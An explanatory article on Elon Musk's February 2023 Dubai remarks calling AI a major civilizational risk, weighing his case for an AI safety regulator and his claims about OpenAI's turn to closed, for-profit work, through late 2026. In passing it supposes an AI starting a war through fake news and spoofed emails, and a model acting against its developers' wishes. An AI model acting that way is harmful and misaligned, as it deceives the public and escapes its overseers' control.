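# Elon Musk's February 2023 remarks on AI at the World Governments Summit

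## What did Musk say about AI in Dubai in February 2023?

Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and the social network Twitter (now X), spoke by video link to the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 15 February 2023. In a conversation of about half an hour, he called artificial intelligence one of the biggest risks to civilization and asked governments to regulate its safety. He also said OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had changed from an open-source nonprofit into a closed, for-profit business. Musk had co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, left its board in 2018 and no longer held a stake in it.

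### The summit and the session

The World Governments Summit, which the press in 2023 mostly called the "World Government Summit", is an annual meeting of officials and business leaders that Dubai has hosted since 2013. The 2023 meeting ran from 13 to 15 February, and the organisers expected 20 presidents, more than 250 ministers and over 10,000 officials and experts, according to Dubai Media Office's *World Government Summit 2023 to kick off on 13 February* (2023). A request for regulation therefore reached people who could act on it. AI was not one of the six official themes, but it came up throughout the programme. For instance, The National's *Elon Musk to appear at World Government Summit in Dubai* (2023) announced a discussion of AI in government between Nick Clegg of Meta and the Emirati minister for AI.

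Musk spoke on the last morning of the summit. The official programme entry, World Government Summit's *A Conversation with Elon Musk 2.0* (2023), lists the session in the plenary hall from 09:00 to 09:37. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the United Arab Emirates' Minister of Cabinet Affairs and the summit's chair, interviewed him.

The title included "2.0" because Al Gergawi had interviewed Musk before. An official notice of the earlier interview, Dubai Protocol's *Al Gergawi interviews Elon Musk about artificial intelligence* (2017), is dated 13 February 2017. Newsweek reported that Musk warned then of machines "much smarter than the smartest human on Earth" and compared their arrival to a visit from super-intelligent aliens, ten or at most twenty years away. He worried that researchers would get carried away, wanted governments to regulate them, and thought that some merger of human and machine intelligence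 might solve "the control problem", the difficulty of keeping such a machine under human direction. He also expected driverless vehicles to put so many people out of work that governments would have to pay everyone a basic income.

AI was only part of Musk's talk. The live blog in Gulf News' *World Government Summit 2023 ends with final day* (2023) carried nine posts of his remarks, only one of them about AI. The rest covered Twitter, his plans for an "everything app", Tesla's near-bankruptcy and the way schools teach mathematics. The National also reported his remarks on aliens, which he said he had seen no evidence of, and on his children's use of social media. Arab News' *Government officials warned over having ‘too much of a world’* (2023) led with his warning against a single world government and left out the AI passage.

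### ChatGPT and the kind of system behind it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eleven weeks before Musk spoke, as a free website where anyone with an account could type a question or an instruction and get a fluent written answer. TechCentral reported that it could draft prose, poetry or computer code on command. Musk had tweeted in December that it was "scary good" and that "dangerously strong AI" was not far off.

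By February, ChatGPT was also business news. Hetzner (2023) noted in the Fortune article *Elon Musk lashes out at the ChatGPT sensation he helped create* that Microsoft had made a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January. Microsoft had then built OpenAI's software into its search engine, Bing, and Google had announced a rival chatbot called Bard. Journalists were asking whether Google could lose its hold on web search and whether professional writers would keep their jobs.

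ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this across a sizeable share of the text on the internet. To write, the trained model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and starts again from the longer text.

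Such a system learns whatever grammar and history it knows because both help it predict text, not because anyone writes them in. News reports at the time often described ChatGPT as "programmed" to understand language, which is misleading. Developers choose the training text and procedure, but they have to test the model to find out what it can do, and this matters for safety.

### The passage on AI

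Al Gergawi asked Musk how he saw technology developing over the next ten years. Ryan Browne's report for the American business channel CNBC is the fullest published version of the reply. The Royal Australian Air Force summarised the report on one of its websites, and Asian Lite's *AI one of biggest risks to civilisation, warns Elon Musk* (2023) reprinted it.

Musk began by saying that ChatGPT had shown people "just how advanced AI has become". The technology had been advanced for some time, he said, but had lacked an interface that most people could use. According to The National (2023), he then said that much more advanced versions were on their way. Shortly after mentioning ChatGPT, he called AI one of the biggest risks to the future of civilization, the statement most outlets used for their headlines. He immediately qualified it by saying that AI was both positive and negative, with great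 promise and capability but also great danger.

Musk used the example of nuclear physics, which had led to both nuclear power stations and nuclear bombs, to show that a single discovery can have a very good use and a very bad one. He did not say in Dubai that AI was as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, though he had said earlier that it was far more dangerous.

Public bodies oversee the safety of aircraft, cars and medicine because those things can hurt people, and Musk wanted "similar oversight" for AI, which he thought was a bigger risk than any of them. He granted that this might slow AI down a little, but said that might be a good thing. According to Hetzner, he had in mind something like the two American agencies for road and air safety, and he urged policymakers not to wait for a tragedy before acting.

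According to Gulf News' *At WGS Dubai, Elon Musk confirms potential timeline for new CEO* (2023), Musk also talked about OpenAI, in which he claimed "a significant role". He said he had helped set it up partly because "Google was not paying enough attention to AI safety", and that it had begun as an open-source nonprofit (open-source work is published for anyone to inspect, use and change) but was now closed-source and for profit. He added that he had no stake in the company, no seat on its board and no control over it.

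Musk's published remarks contain very little detail about the danger he warned of. He gave no probability that AI would do serious harm to civilization and no date by which it might. He also did not say whether the harm would come from people misusing AI, from machines escaping human control, or from something else. The closest he came, in Gulf News' paraphrase, was to say that civilization could be under threat if something went wrong with AI and people reacted too slowly, which leaves open what might go wrong. He was more specific about electric cars. Modern Diplomacy's *Dubai Summit* (2023) records his prediction, in the same session, that replacing the world's cars would take 20 years even if every new one were electric. He had also been more specific about AI on the same stage in 2017, when he said he feared a machine more intelligent than any human.

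### The exact words

News reports differ on the wording of the talk's best-known sentence. CNBC quoted it as "One of the biggest risks to the future of civilization is AI". Hetzner printed a question, "What are the biggest risks to the future of civilization?", and went straight on to the positive and negative sides of AI. The quotation in the Gulf News live blog begins a moment later, at "That is AI".

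Some outlets put their own paraphrases inside quotation marks. The clearest case is *Elon Musk calls ChatGPT a danger to civilisation* (Das, 2023), an article for the Indian news site Firstpost. It follows CNBC's text nearly sentence by sentence, with synonyms swapped in. CNBC quoted Musk as saying that he had no "open stake" in OpenAI, which is probably a mishearing of "ownership stake". Das's article changed this to "no open investment", which makes sense only as a rewording of CNBC's phrase.

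| Source | The opening | The danger | The comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Lite, reprinting CNBC | "One of the biggest risks to the future of civilization is AI" | "with that comes great danger" | "a bigger risk to society than cars or planes or medicine" |
| Hetzner | "What are the biggest risks to the future of civilization?" | "with that also comes great danger" | "a bigger risk to society than cars or planes or medicine" |
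| Gulf News, live blog | "That is AI, it's both positive and negative" | "also with that comes great danger" | none |
| Das | "AI is one of the greatest threats to the survival of humanity" | "with that comes huge peril" | "a greater risk to civilization than cars, aircraft, or medicine" |

Firstpost's version is not a direct quotation of Musk, and its rewording makes his claims larger. A threat to the survival of humanity is a threat of extinction, while a civilization can collapse and leave most of its people alive. Firstpost also changed "society" to "civilization" in the comparison with cars and planes.

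It is harder to choose between CNBC's statement and Hetzner's question. A recording would settle it, and Tesla North (2023) posted a video of almost 35 minutes on the day of the talk. The written evidence leans towards CNBC's version. "One of the" and "what are the" sound much alike when spoken quickly, so one is probably a mishearing of the other. Musk also doesn't properly answer the question in Hetzner's version, since his next words are about AI being both good and bad. The fragment in Gulf News, "That is AI", looks like the end of a sentence that finished with "is AI", as CNBC's does. Gulf News seems to have used a poor transcription, since its news report has Musk saying that something is "basically upside down AI", presumably his remark about slowing AI down. Such errors suggest that nobody had edited the transcription, so the fragment is less likely to have been reworded.

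Asian Lite reprinted CNBC's version, Das reworded it, and Business Insider credited the quotation to CNBC. All three rely on one reporter's notes, so the number of outlets that carried this version should not count for much.

CNBC's version adds the phrase "one of", so Musk placed AI among the biggest risks but did not rank it first. This fits the rest of the session, in which he also called too much cooperation between governments a "civilizational risk" and compared civilization to a small candle that could easily go out.

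### Was he right about ChatGPT?

Musk made two factual claims that can be checked against the record. The first was that ChatGPT had put an accessible interface on AI "that has been present for a few years", in Gulf News' wording.

Musk was right about the dates. OpenAI published GPT-3, a large language model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020, and let selected developers build on it from that summer. By November 2021 developers in supported countries could sign up without a waiting list. GPT-3 could already write passable articles, answer questions and produce some computer code. But people had to use it through a page meant for programmers and know how to word their prompts, because the model was trained only to continue text. Given a question, it might produce three more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

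The word "interface" leaves out a second kind of training, on human feedback, that OpenAI added between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. People first wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. Other people then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a separate model to predict those rankings. Finally, it adjusted the language model to produce answers with high predicted rankings. In early 2022, OpenAI's researchers reported that human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

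ChatGPT was trained by the same procedure, with the addition of practice conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, a successor to GPT-3, although CNBC reported that it ran on GPT-3 itself. The change in November 2022 was therefore partly a free chat window and partly a model that did what people asked. In Musk's defence, developers had been able to use models trained on human feedback since January 2022. His "few years" is right for the underlying technology but too long for what made it pleasant to use.

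His second claim, about much more advanced versions, came true 27 days later, when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated US bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth.

This was a safe prediction. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and had spent the months since then on testing and safety work. Some of the public was already using it through Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which had opened in limited preview on 7 February, eight days before Musk spoke. Microsoft disclosed on the day of GPT-4's release that the chatbot had been running on an early version of the model all along.

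## Does his case for a government AI safety regulator hold up?

Musk's argument makes a good case for public oversight of the most powerful AI systems. It is weaker on how dangerous AI is, which he asserted without giving reasons, and it doesn't settle what kind of regulator AI needs. Put together from his remarks in Dubai, the argument has five steps:

1. Technologies that can endanger the public, such as aircraft, cars and medicines, have safety regulators.
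2. AI is a bigger danger to society than any of those.
3. AI has no such regulator.
4. Governments that wait for a disaster before creating one will act too late.
5. So governments should regulate AI now, and accept that this may slow it down a little.

### The 2017 version

Musk had made the core of this argument to US state governors at a meeting in Rhode Island on 15 July 2017. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk warns AI is a 'fundamental risk'*, he told them that governments normally create a regulatory agency only after many bad things have happened, the public has protested and years have passed. He said society could live with that delay for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because their failures harmed some individuals but not society as a whole. He thought AI could end civilization, so he called it "a rare case" in which governments had to act first.

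As an example of the harm, he told the governors that an AI might start a war by spreading fake news, spoofing email accounts and putting out false press releases. He said a regulator should first learn as much as possible about the technology, and should be able to tell competing companies to pause and make sure their work was safe. He added that he was against overregulation.

### Do regulators always come too late?

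The history of Musk's three examples supports his account. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required drug makers to show that new medicines were safe before selling them. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency (now the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA) in 1958. In 1966, when about 50,000 Americans died on the roads, Congress passed a law that led to federal safety standards for cars.

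But those disasters also taught regulators what to require. Engineers know a great deal about why aircraft crash because investigators have spent decades examining wreckage. An AI regulator that started work before any disaster would have less evidence and might guard against the wrong risks.

The fourth step therefore depends on what the first serious AI disaster would look like. Governments can learn from AI accidents if they start small and grow, as they did with aircraft, but not if the first one could bring down a civilization. Musk assumed the first one could be that severe and did not argue for it. His 2017 remarks pointed to a partial solution, which is that a regulator can gather some evidence without waiting for deaths by testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and collecting reports of near misses.

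### Is AI a bigger danger than cars?

By 2023, AI had caused far fewer deaths than road crashes, which kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Musk's claim only makes sense if it is about expected harm, the size of a possible disaster multiplied by its probability.

Musk estimated that probability at a conference in Riyadh in October 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, quoted him as saying that AI would most likely be great but that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance "that it goes bad". If "bad" means the death of all 8 billion people, a 10% chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths, as many as road crashes would cause in more than 650 years. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance amounts to 8 million expected deaths, or nearly seven years of road deaths. A one-in-a-million chance, however, amounts to only 8,000, or two and a half days of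 road deaths.

So Musk could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still be right that AI is the bigger danger. But the comparison needs an estimate, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. People who disagree about the second step mostly disagree about that estimate.

### Did AI have no rules in February 2023?

Some rules already applied to AI, but no public body then had the job of checking the most capable systems for dangers to society at large. The third step was therefore right in the sense that matters most to Musk's argument.

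The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021. EU governments had agreed on their position in December 2022, and the European Parliament was still working on its own. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set safety requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. China's rules on synthetic media had taken effect on 10 January 2023. They required companies to verify their users' identities and to label AI-made text, images, audio and video that might mislead the public. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January, less than three weeks before the speech. Companies could choose whether to follow its advice on finding and managing risks.

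Existing agencies also had power over AI inside the products they already regulated, and this included the driving software in Musk's own cars.

### Three kinds of safety regulation

Musk grouped aircraft, cars and medicines together, but American regulators treat them differently. Medicines need pre-market approval, meaning nobody may sell one until a regulator has judged it safe. A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then normally runs three rounds of trials on people. It sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration, whose staff decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

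Aircraft also need approval, and oversight continues for as long as they fly. The FAA approves each type's design after analysis and flight tests, then the factory's production system, and then each aircraft. It also licenses airlines, pilots and mechanics.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes standards for things like brakes and airbags, and each carmaker certifies that its own cars meet them, without needing the agency's approval before selling them. The agency can test cars already on sale and investigate complaints. If it finds a safety defect, it can require a recall, in which the carmaker fixes or withdraws cars already in use.

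Musk's examples don't fit his fourth step equally well. NHTSA, one of the two agencies Hetzner named as Musk's models, does much of its work after a product is on the road.

### Tesla's recall

Tesla went through this process the same week. On 15 February, the day Musk spoke, it filed a recall notice for 362,758 cars with its "Full Self-Driving Beta" software, and NHTSA announced the recall the next day. Despite its name, the software only assists a driver, who must watch the road and be ready to take over.

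NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) describes four situations in which a car might break traffic law before the driver could step in. It might enter an intersection on a yellow light that was about to turn red, stop too briefly at a stop sign, respond wrongly to a change in the speed limit, or drive straight from a turn-only lane. NHTSA raised these concerns on 25 January and asked for a recall. Tesla agreed on 7 February, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related, knew of no injuries or deaths, and planned to fix the cars with a software update sent over the internet.

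Musk tweeted that using the word "recall" for such an update was "anachronistic and just flat wrong" (Capelouto, 2023, *Tesla recalls over 350,000 cars that use its beta self-driving system*). The legal term refers to the safety defect, not to where the repair happens, though he had a point about convenience, since nobody had to take a car to a garage. Tesla called the recall voluntary, but NHTSA said in a statement carried by Michigan Public (2023) that the law required it and that the agency's own tests had found the problem.

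This partly supports Musk's proposal. A government agency tested an AI product, found a fault that its maker disputed, and got it corrected before anyone was known to have been hurt. But the correction came after the software was already in use. Tesla had opened it to every North American buyer in November 2022, and to a smaller group before that, so the public shared the road with it while the agency investigated. Senators Markey and Blumenthal, who had criticised the software earlier, called the recall "long overdue" in *Markey, Blumenthal Joint Statement on Tesla's Recall of Full Self-Driving Beta Software* (2023).

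### Which kind would suit AI?

Recalls work for a chatbot that runs on its maker's computers, because the company can change or withdraw it for every user at once, much as Tesla updated its cars. They don't work once a company has published a model for anyone to download, since it cannot get the copies back. They also don't help with a harm too large to undo, which is the kind that worried Musk, so his reasoning points towards approval in advance.

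Approval needs a test that predicts harm, though, and AI is harder to test than a drug. A drug trial measures what one substance does to patients with one condition, whereas a large language model has no fixed list of uses, and people often discover new abilities after its release. A model could also do damage before it goes on sale, if thieves copied it or it acted against its developers' wishes inside the company. So the aviation approach, in which the regulator oversees the manufacturer as well as the product, probably fits the most capable systems best. Recalls would be enough for most other AI products.

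### The nuclear comparison

Musk's remark about nuclear power and nuclear bombs supports the modest point that a technology can be valuable and still need strict control. Governments accept this for reactors. The United States requires a federal licence to run one, and international inspectors check that civilian programmes do not supply weapons.

Musk's comparison of AI to nuclear technology leaves out that nuclear weapons can be controlled because they need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to produce in secret. Anyone with a trained AI model can copy it in minutes. The nearest equivalent for AI is the large stock of advanced chips needed to train the strongest models, and governments can track those chips to some extent. Power stations and bombs are also separate objects, while a single AI model can help users design both medicines and poisons.

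The comparison also bears on the fifth step, accepting some delay. Critics of American nuclear regulation argue that it made reactors so expensive that utilities kept burning coal, and coal smoke kills people every year. Delaying AI could cause similar hidden harm, such as by delaying new medicines. Musk did not weigh this harm, but a small delay would still be worth accepting if he was right about the size of the danger.

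### Objections

Musk later made one of the main objections himself, that officials don't understand AI well enough to judge it. It is a serious objection because AI companies pay far more than governments and the technology changes within months. But regulators of medicines and aircraft hire specialists and make companies supply the evidence, and NHTSA found the fault in Tesla's software with its own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023, has tested models from the leading companies. Leaving the checking to industry experts is also risky. The FAA had delegated much of the approval of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

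Critics also argue that regulation protects the companies that are already ahead, since they can afford the lawyers and the testing. The libertarian magazine Reason made this charge in the headline of *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026). The risk is real, but lawmakers can reduce it by exempting small developers. For example, California's 2024 bill SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

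Others say that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that AI already causes. *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* (Seal, 2023) described this dispute at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where some participants cared most about discrimination and misinformation. A regulator could deal with both catastrophic risks and current harms, since rules on testing and incident reporting help with either. But Musk's own conduct gives the objection some support. *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) cited an attendee of a closed US Senate meeting in September 2023 who heard him tell senators to worry about "deeper AI" and not about self-driving cars. NHTSA had made Tesla recall its driving software seven months earlier.

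### The warning against world government

Arab News gave the longest account of why Musk thought that "too much cooperation between governments" was itself a civilizational risk. He said that civilizations have always risen and fallen, but humanity survived because they were far apart. When Rome fell, the Islamic world was thriving and preserved much of its knowledge. If a single world civilization fell, there would be no other to do the same.

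This is compatible with national AI regulators, which is all he asked for. In aviation, countries have gone further without merging their governments. A United Nations agency sets common safety standards, and each country runs its own regulator.

A dangerous system built in a country with weak rules could cause the kind of AI disaster Musk feared anywhere in the world, so strict regulation in one country would not be enough. The few countries able to build the strongest systems would have to agree on some limits. Musk warned only against "too much" cooperation, which leaves room for such an agreement, and he has since acted as if he accepts the need for one. At the British summit, he thanked Prime Minister Rishi Sunak for inviting China, which signed a declaration there with 27 other countries on AI's potential for "catastrophic" harm.

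### What Musk has said about regulation since

Musk's position hardly changed for about 18 months after Dubai. He told Sunak in November 2023 that regulation would be annoying but that "having a referee is a good thing". On 26 August 2024 he wrote on X that it was "a tough call", but that California should probably pass SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Several AI companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

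Musk returned to the World Governments Summit by video on 13 February 2025, by then leading President Donald Trump's effort to cut the federal government. According to Salina Post's *Musk to world leaders* (2025), he said the United States needed to "delete entire agencies" so they could not grow back. His examples were the foreign aid agency and a fund that promotes democracy, not safety regulators, and he warned about AI in the same talk, so the remark doesn't contradict his case for an AI regulator. But the administration's job cuts that month also reached the FAA and NHTSA, the two agencies he had held up as models in 2023.

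Musk's proposal had changed by the time The Economist interviewed him in July 2026. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he wanted the leading AI companies to talk every few weeks and to examine each other's new models for a week or two before release. He wanted government to step in only if a company failed to work on a problem that others had flagged, and he doubted that an official without deep technical knowledge could tell whether a model was fit for release. The Economist's own article, published in Australia by The Nightly as *THE ECONOMIST*, adds that he wanted Chinese companies to take part and the reviewers to report risks to both Washington and Beijing.

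Rival companies have the expertise and a reason to look hard for faults. They also have reasons to exaggerate a competitor's problems, or to go easy on each other so that everyone can release sooner. Two weeks is short compared with the months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4. The reviewers could not stop a release, so the plan still relies on officials to judge technical disputes, which Musk doubted they could do.

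Musk moved further from his 2023 position in September. At a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, he said that governments should allow new technology by default and regulate it once problems appear, according to *머스크·저커버그, G20에 "AI 규제 풀고 데이터센터 늘려야* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on news agencies. In 2017 and 2023 he had argued that this approach was too dangerous for AI. His new position matched that of the American hosts, who were pressing other countries to avoid new AI rules, according to *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (Geo News, 2026).

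Later that month, Duprey (2026) wrote in *Gang of 3* that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had reportedly each persuaded Trump to back away from a new AI oversight body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed the body, which would be funded by the industry and would test the strongest models before release. The three men argued that it would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That is a fair objection to a body funded by the leading companies, but a weaker one to the independent government agency Musk had asked for in Dubai. In July, Musk had used Hassabis's proposal as the starting point for his own.

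### What he now says about the size of the risk

Musk has not said that the danger has shrunk. In the July 2026 interview, the interviewer reminded him of his 10% to 20% estimate and asked whether he had changed his view. According to the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he answered that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side. Asked again about the figure, he talked about the eventual end of the universe. According to the summary published with the transcript, he repeated the estimate, but in the exchange only the interviewer mentions it.

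Senator Ted Cruz gave the same range that September, saying Musk had told him that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of destroying humanity, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). This account is second-hand, and destroying humanity is a worse outcome than AI that "goes bad", the wording from 2024. Musk's most recent statement is from a podcast by the American magazine Tablet, released on 1 December 2026. He said that a superintelligence might kill everyone or almost everyone, and that the probability was not zero, according to РИА Новости's *Человечество может оказаться под угрозой из-за развития ИИ, заявил Маск* (2026).

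A lower estimate of the risk therefore doesn't explain why he changed his mind about regulation. In July he said it was because nobody, himself included, can stop AI's progress. That is an argument against trying to halt AI, but not against a safety regulator, since the FAA regulates flying without trying to stop it.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States still has no federal agency like the one Musk asked for. In a June 2026 executive order, Trump asked companies to show the government their new models voluntarily, and in September he again preferred self-regulation to government rules, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). But his administration has intervened in individual cases. In the spring it asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model very good at finding security flaws in software, as Transformer's *Government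 control of AI has begun* reported.

California has required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported new proposals there in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. The European Union has gone furthest towards what Musk described in Dubai. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

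## Was he right about how OpenAI had changed?

What Musk said in Dubai about OpenAI was mostly accurate, though "for profit" left out the nonprofit that still governed the company. On 17 February 2023, two days after the talk, he went further, writing on Twitter that OpenAI was now a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft" and that this was "Not what I intended at all". The first claim was exaggerated, and the second is hard to reconcile with his wish in 2017 for a for-profit OpenAI under his own control.

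### His part in founding it

Musk was being modest when he said he had played "a significant role" in OpenAI. He set it up in December 2015 with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, the engineer Greg Brockman, the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever and several others, and he and Altman were its first co-chairs. In a May interview with CNBC (2023), he said he had chosen the name and had persuaded Sutskever to join after Sutskever had changed his mind several times. In February 2023, Altman told Musk privately that he didn't think OpenAI would have happened without him, according to messages published by Internal Tech Emails (2026) in *The fate of civilization is at stake*.

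Musk has been less reliable about how much he gave. In March 2023 he tweeted that he had donated about $100 million. Two months later he told CNBC it was "on the order of $50 million", but said he wasn't sure of the exact number. The figure at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI was $38 million, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). That is the best figure, since both sides had reason to check it, and it fits OpenAI's 2024 statement that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. He therefore gave at most a third of the donations.

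### Google and safety

Musk founded OpenAI because he thought Google paid too little attention to AI safety, a concern that goes back to his friendship with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He told CNBC that he used to stay at Page's house and urge him late into the evening to be careful with AI. Musk said Page was "quite cavalier about it" and finally called him a "specist" for preferring human consciousness to machine consciousness. Google had bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Musk thought Google then had three quarters of the world's AI talent.

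This is one man's account of private conversations, but it partly fits Altman's testimony that the founders didn't think any one person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work. So the founders worried about who would own the technology as well as whether it would be safe. Musk mentioned only safety in Dubai, but in his tweet he called OpenAI a "counterweight to Google".

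### From open to closed

OpenAI did begin as a nonprofit and promise openness, with some room for exceptions. In its founding announcement, it encouraged researchers to publish their papers and code. Its certificate of incorporation said it would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable".

Musk knew early on that the openness might not last. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building powerful AI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results. Musk agreed, according to emails OpenAI published in March 2024.

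OpenAI closed its main models in stages. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce misleading text, then released it that November. In 2020 it published a paper on GPT-3's method but kept the weights, the parameters others would need to run the model, private. It sold access to GPT-3, and that September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model. OpenAI still published some smaller systems, such as the speech-recognition model Whisper in 2022, but "closed-source" was a fair description of the models that had made it famous. The description remains fair for its strongest models, although OpenAI released two open-weight language models in August 2025.

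Closing OpenAI's models was not necessarily bad for safety. A company cannot recall a published model, so a person worried about dangerous AI has a reason to prefer closed ones. Musk complained about secrecy and asked for safety regulation in the same talk without saying how the two fit together. He gave CNBC a partial answer, that the profit motive can itself be dangerous.

### For profit, up to a point

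OpenAI created a capped-profit company in March 2019 because it needed far more money for computing than donors would give. The first investors could get back no more than 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed the company and, as Hetzner noted at the time, had ultimate control over its intellectual property.

Musk was therefore right to call the company that sold ChatGPT and paid most of the staff "for profit", but the term did not fit the body in charge of it. He was wrong to say "maximum-profit", since the structure was meant to limit profit. In practice the limit was loose, because a cap of 100 times the investment makes no difference until a company has become enormously valuable.

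Musk was also right that he had no stake, board seat or control. OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares when he left its board in February 2018, a year before there was a company to invest in, so news reports that he "no longer" held a stake were misleading. When he spoke in Dubai, he still had a personal connection to the board through Shivon Zilis, the mother of some of his children, who was a director until the following month.

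### Did Microsoft control it?

Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and announced a much larger investment, reportedly $10 billion, in January 2023. Musk told CNBC he thought this amounted to control because Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's software and model weights and could cut OpenAI off at any point. He worried that Microsoft might be "more in control" than OpenAI's leaders realised.

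That is a good argument that Microsoft had leverage, because OpenAI also depended on its data centres, but it doesn't show that Microsoft had legal control. Fortune (2024) called Microsoft a "49% shareholder", but press reports of the 2023 deal described 49% as a share in the for-profit arm. That stake gave Microsoft no vote on the nonprofit's board, which could hire and fire the chief executive.

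The board used that power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Microsoft could not prevent the dismissal, as a company that controlled OpenAI could have, but it had enough influence to help reverse it quickly. Britain's competition regulator similarly concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control.

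### What he had intended

By 2017 the founders agreed that donations would never cover the billions of dollars they expected to need, but they disagreed about who would run a company that could raise the money. Musk wanted to be chief executive, and two of his co-founders objected that he would hold too much power, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. He also proposed merging OpenAI with Tesla.

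OpenAI published more of the correspondence in December 2024. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that his proposed structure could leave him with absolute control over AGI. He answered that they could start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He also said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. When he left the board, he wrote that he would keep paying the rent and supporting OpenAI "in spirit".

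OpenAI based its reply to his accusations on this episode. Its lawyers said that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk sued because he could not have unilateral control, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They also argued that he had donated without conditions, The Decoder (2026) reported. In a statement during the lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that Musk had been right in 2017 that its structure needed to evolve.

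Musk had evidence too. Before giving any money, he told Altman that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Altman replied some weeks later that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. Brockman wrote in his journal that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

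Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a narrower complaint than Musk had in his tweet. He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. On this view, a nonprofit may own a business as long as the business serves it. This position is more defensible, and it is consistent with most of what Musk did in 2017. But a merger with Tesla would also have put the charity's work inside a commercial company, with Musk in charge. He had been willing to give up the nonprofit form, though he had not intended Altman and Microsoft to profit from OpenAI.

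### Altman's messages

Altman wrote to Musk on 18 February 2023, the day after the tweet. He recalled a television interview in which Musk had described being attacked by his own heroes. Altman wrote that Musk was his hero, and that Musk's attacks on OpenAI felt the same way. He admitted that OpenAI had got some things wrong, but he thought it had ensured that neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to sole control of AGI.

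Musk apologised for being hurtful and added, "but the fate of civilization is at stake". Altman agreed that it was, asked what OpenAI should do differently, and said he couldn't see how attacks posted on Twitter helped. The published exchange, which Fortune (2026) also reported from the court papers, contains no answer to either point.

The reply shows that Musk connected the two subjects of his Dubai talk, the danger of AI and OpenAI's conduct, in private as well as in public. He still didn't say what OpenAI was doing that put civilization at risk.

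### Musk v. Altman

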